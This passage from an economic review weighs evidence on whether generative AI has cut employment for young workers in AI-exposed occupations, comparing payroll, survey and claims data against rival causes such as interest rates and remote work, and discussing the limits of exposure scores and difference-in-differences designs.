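Earlier trends also complicate the comparison. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the other 17 are harder to dismiss, because relative employment was back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years. That rules out a simple return to normal, but not a slower structural change that began before ChatGPT.

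The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was −13.2 points in the ADP sample but −2.2 in the American Community Survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at −23.1 and −21.3, but differ widely in education, health and public administration, where the gap is −7.4 in the ADP sample and +24.5 in the survey. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey. Young people may also have moved to exposed jobs at employers that don't use ADP. Such a move would count as a loss in the ADP sample, which follows a fixed set of mostly larger firms.

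Government records of employers point in the same direction as ADP's data. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, compared combinations of industry and state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Industries are a cruder guide to AI exposure than occupations, because a software company also employs cleaners, but the government data don't depend on which employers buy ADP's services.

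### Unemployment and job finding

Studies of unemployment have mostly found smaller effects, or none. In a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to compare workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with those whose score is zero. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and the small rise for exposed workers was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

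The comparison could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A recession confined to exposed occupations that doubled their unemployment from 3 to 6 percent would show up. A rise from 3 to 3.7 percent probably would not, though it would mean almost 300,000 more unemployed people among the roughly 40 million workers in the top quarter by exposure.

Slower hiring can cause a rise of about that size without any extra layoffs. Suppose 1 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one. The unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or 3.8 percent. If only 20 percent find a job each month, it settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or 4.8 percent.

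*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations do not leave or lose their jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones. This contradicts Massenkoff and McCrory less than it seems to, because Kaymak wrote eight months later and scored occupations by what AI can do instead of by what people use Claude for.

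Massenkoff and McCrory also found that, since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level, relative to other occupations. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall for people over 25. The current version of their chart is safer to reuse, since TechInformed reports that the original swapped the labels of the two groups.

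Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results show how the choice of score can matter. They compared the change in unemployment between 2022–23 and 2024–25 for the most exposed workers and for everyone else, using the AIOE in their main analysis and then four other scores. With the two scores produced by language models, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more for exposed workers. The other three showed no detectable difference. Estimates in this field often change with the rater or the platform behind the score. Even before ChatGPT, no single score predicted unemployment well. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023), the best one explained 11 percent of the variation in unemployment insurance claims between 2010 and 2020.

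The choice of score cannot explain why the payroll study differs so much from the others, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, including the AIOE and the Copilot score, and young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10 to 13 percent. The age group matters more. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 percent fall in their exposed jobs lowers employment across all ages by less than 1 percent.

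Results also depend on whether a study measures employment in exposed occupations or unemployment. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers young people's employment in exposed occupations but is not unemployed. This may be why Fairlie and Wu found little sign of a rise in unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. The group's unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for summer, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

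Unlike unemployment rates by occupation, Fairlie and Wu's data include graduates looking for their first job. But AI may also affect their comparison groups, for example if young people without degrees lose customer service jobs. Graduates' unemployment is almost 2 percentage points higher in these three months than in the rest of the year, so comparing summer 2026 with the previous winter would have shown an alarming but misleading rise.

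Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), Federal Reserve economists in Chicago, found in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that employment and pay grew from 2019 to 2024 in occupations that score high on Copilot use. Their period begins three years before ChatGPT, includes the boom in work that people could do at home, and ends two years before the latest payroll data. Their data also cover workers of all ages. Growth over those five years does not rule out a decline among beginners in the last two.

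### Deterioration before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues followed unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They divided the number of people claiming benefits in each major occupational group and state by the number employed there, to approximate the chance that a worker in the group is claiming. The chance is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed groups, such as computer and mathematical occupations, than in construction. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, then shrank quickly from early 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters. Claims among the most exposed workers stopped rising relative to others soon after ChatGPT appeared, when the effect of AI should have been starting.

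Graduates' careers show a similar pattern. Using LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes months before ChatGPT's release. They also entered better-paid jobs at lower rates, whether or not those jobs were exposed. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their peers, but the records end in December 2024, which left less time to observe them. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had again found work faster than their peers.

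These results weaken the case for using November 2022 as a natural experiment. They don't refute the payroll finding, because unemployment claims mostly miss people who have never had a job. Across the whole workforce, claims in exposed occupations have risen back to about their pre-pandemic level, while employment among beginners in those occupations has fallen well below its own pre-pandemic level.

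Interest rates are one rival explanation, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued early on that economists had wrongly attributed the decline to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In Frank and colleagues' regressions, the period after ChatGPT has a large and highly significant association with exposed workers' claims, but the association disappears once they let the effect of interest rates differ by exposure. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because rates were near zero until March 2022 and have been much higher ever since, so a variable for high rates closely resembles one for "after ChatGPT".

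In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. By their measure, the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. That measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may underestimate how much high rates hurt software companies. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment.

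Remote work is the other main possible cause of the decline in junior hiring. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work seems to him the likelier cause. OPB also describes a New York Fed analysis that found companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. A manager can't easily train a beginner who is never in the office. Remote jobs and AI-exposed jobs largely overlap, so only a few occupations can help a regression separate the two causes.

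Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduates' unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work. But remote work alone can't explain the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues still see in exposed occupations people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Using online profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the association with AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this result but could not reproduce it in the payroll data.

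Two further causes apply mainly to software. Employers hired too many developers during the pandemic, and from 2022 a US tax rule made companies spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years. The payroll estimates barely change without computer occupations and shrink only slightly without technology firms, so these causes can't explain most of the gap.

### What happens to everyone, and to people who switch

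Difference-in-differences only measures how one group changed relative to another. If AI reduced employment by 3 percent in every occupation, or increased it by 3 percent, the estimate would be zero. Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if it was the same in both groups. That rule is reasonable while AI leaves many tasks untouched, but their method would miss a general slowdown even if AI had caused it.

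Much of the recent weakness in the job market extends beyond highly exposed occupations. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) examines why unemployed Americans are taking longer to find work. The chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but less exposed workers account for roughly half of the total decline since mid-2023. A comparison of more and less exposed workers does not measure the decline common to both groups.

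The comparison also gives a wrong estimate when workers move between the groups. Say that exposed and less exposed occupations have 100,000 jobs each, and neither number would change without AI. AI then eliminates 5,000 exposed jobs, and all 5,000 workers find jobs in less exposed occupations. Employment therefore falls by 5 percent in the exposed group and rises by 5 percent in the other. The estimated effect is −10 percentage points, twice the true loss in exposed occupations, although total employment hasn't changed.

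If the displaced workers stay unemployed and compete for less exposed jobs, the error goes the other way. Unemployed people who last worked in less exposed jobs also take longer to find work, so unemployment rises in both groups and the gap between them understates the damage.

The payroll figures show how much this could matter. Suppose AI changed which jobs 22- to 25-year-olds got but not how many they held in total. Without AI, both groups of occupations would then have shrunk by 2 percent, as total employment in this age group did. Exposed employment would be 9 percent below that level (0.89 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.91), which is less than half of the 19 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but that doesn't rule out such a shift, because a graduate who takes a less exposed first job never switches.

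### Comparing employers that use AI with those that do not

Every bookkeeper gets the same exposure score, whether or not the employer has bought any AI. A more direct design compares changes in firms that adopt AI with changes in firms that don't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this design promising but can't use it, because ADP's records do not identify the firms.

The results so far are mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to work on generative AI, and found that from 2023 junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms. Frank and colleagues note that in the same data, junior employment had already stopped growing in mid-2022, while senior employment kept rising. They also cite an analysis of job postings that found no reduction in hiring where adoption was highest, and a Danish study that found no measurable effect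 of chatbots on earnings, even where almost everyone used them.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may already differ from other firms, a problem that occupational scores mostly avoid. A fast-growing company may buy AI because it has money, and a company in trouble may buy it to justify cuts. Hampole and colleagues tried to get around this by using data on which universities firms had recruited from years earlier, but few researchers have such data. Measuring adoption from job advertisements also misses firms that only buy chatbot subscriptions. Counting those firms as non-adopters makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

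Jobs moving between firms distort this design in the same way as jobs moving between occupations. If a firm that adopts AI wins a competitor's customers, its employment rises and the competitor's falls, so the comparison shows a gain even when total employment is unchanged. Firms may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon. In one experiment, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans, which suggests that firms stop hiring early less often than one might expect.

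Another design compares occupations within the same firm. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, uses online career profiles from large firms and controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month. Early-career employment fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, by similar amounts in the United States and the European Union. This makes a US tax rule an unlikely cause, but higher interest rates and remote work remain possible causes because they affected Europe too. The paper's exposure score draws on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks. If journalists wrote more about AI replacing programmers because companies had stopped hiring them, the score would partly measure the fall in employment itself.

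Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried using adoption data once, sorting states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most use, and fell least in the states with the least use. But the states with the most use may also have more technology companies and remote jobs. Records showing which employers use AI, which workers have access to it and when they got it would allow a much better test.
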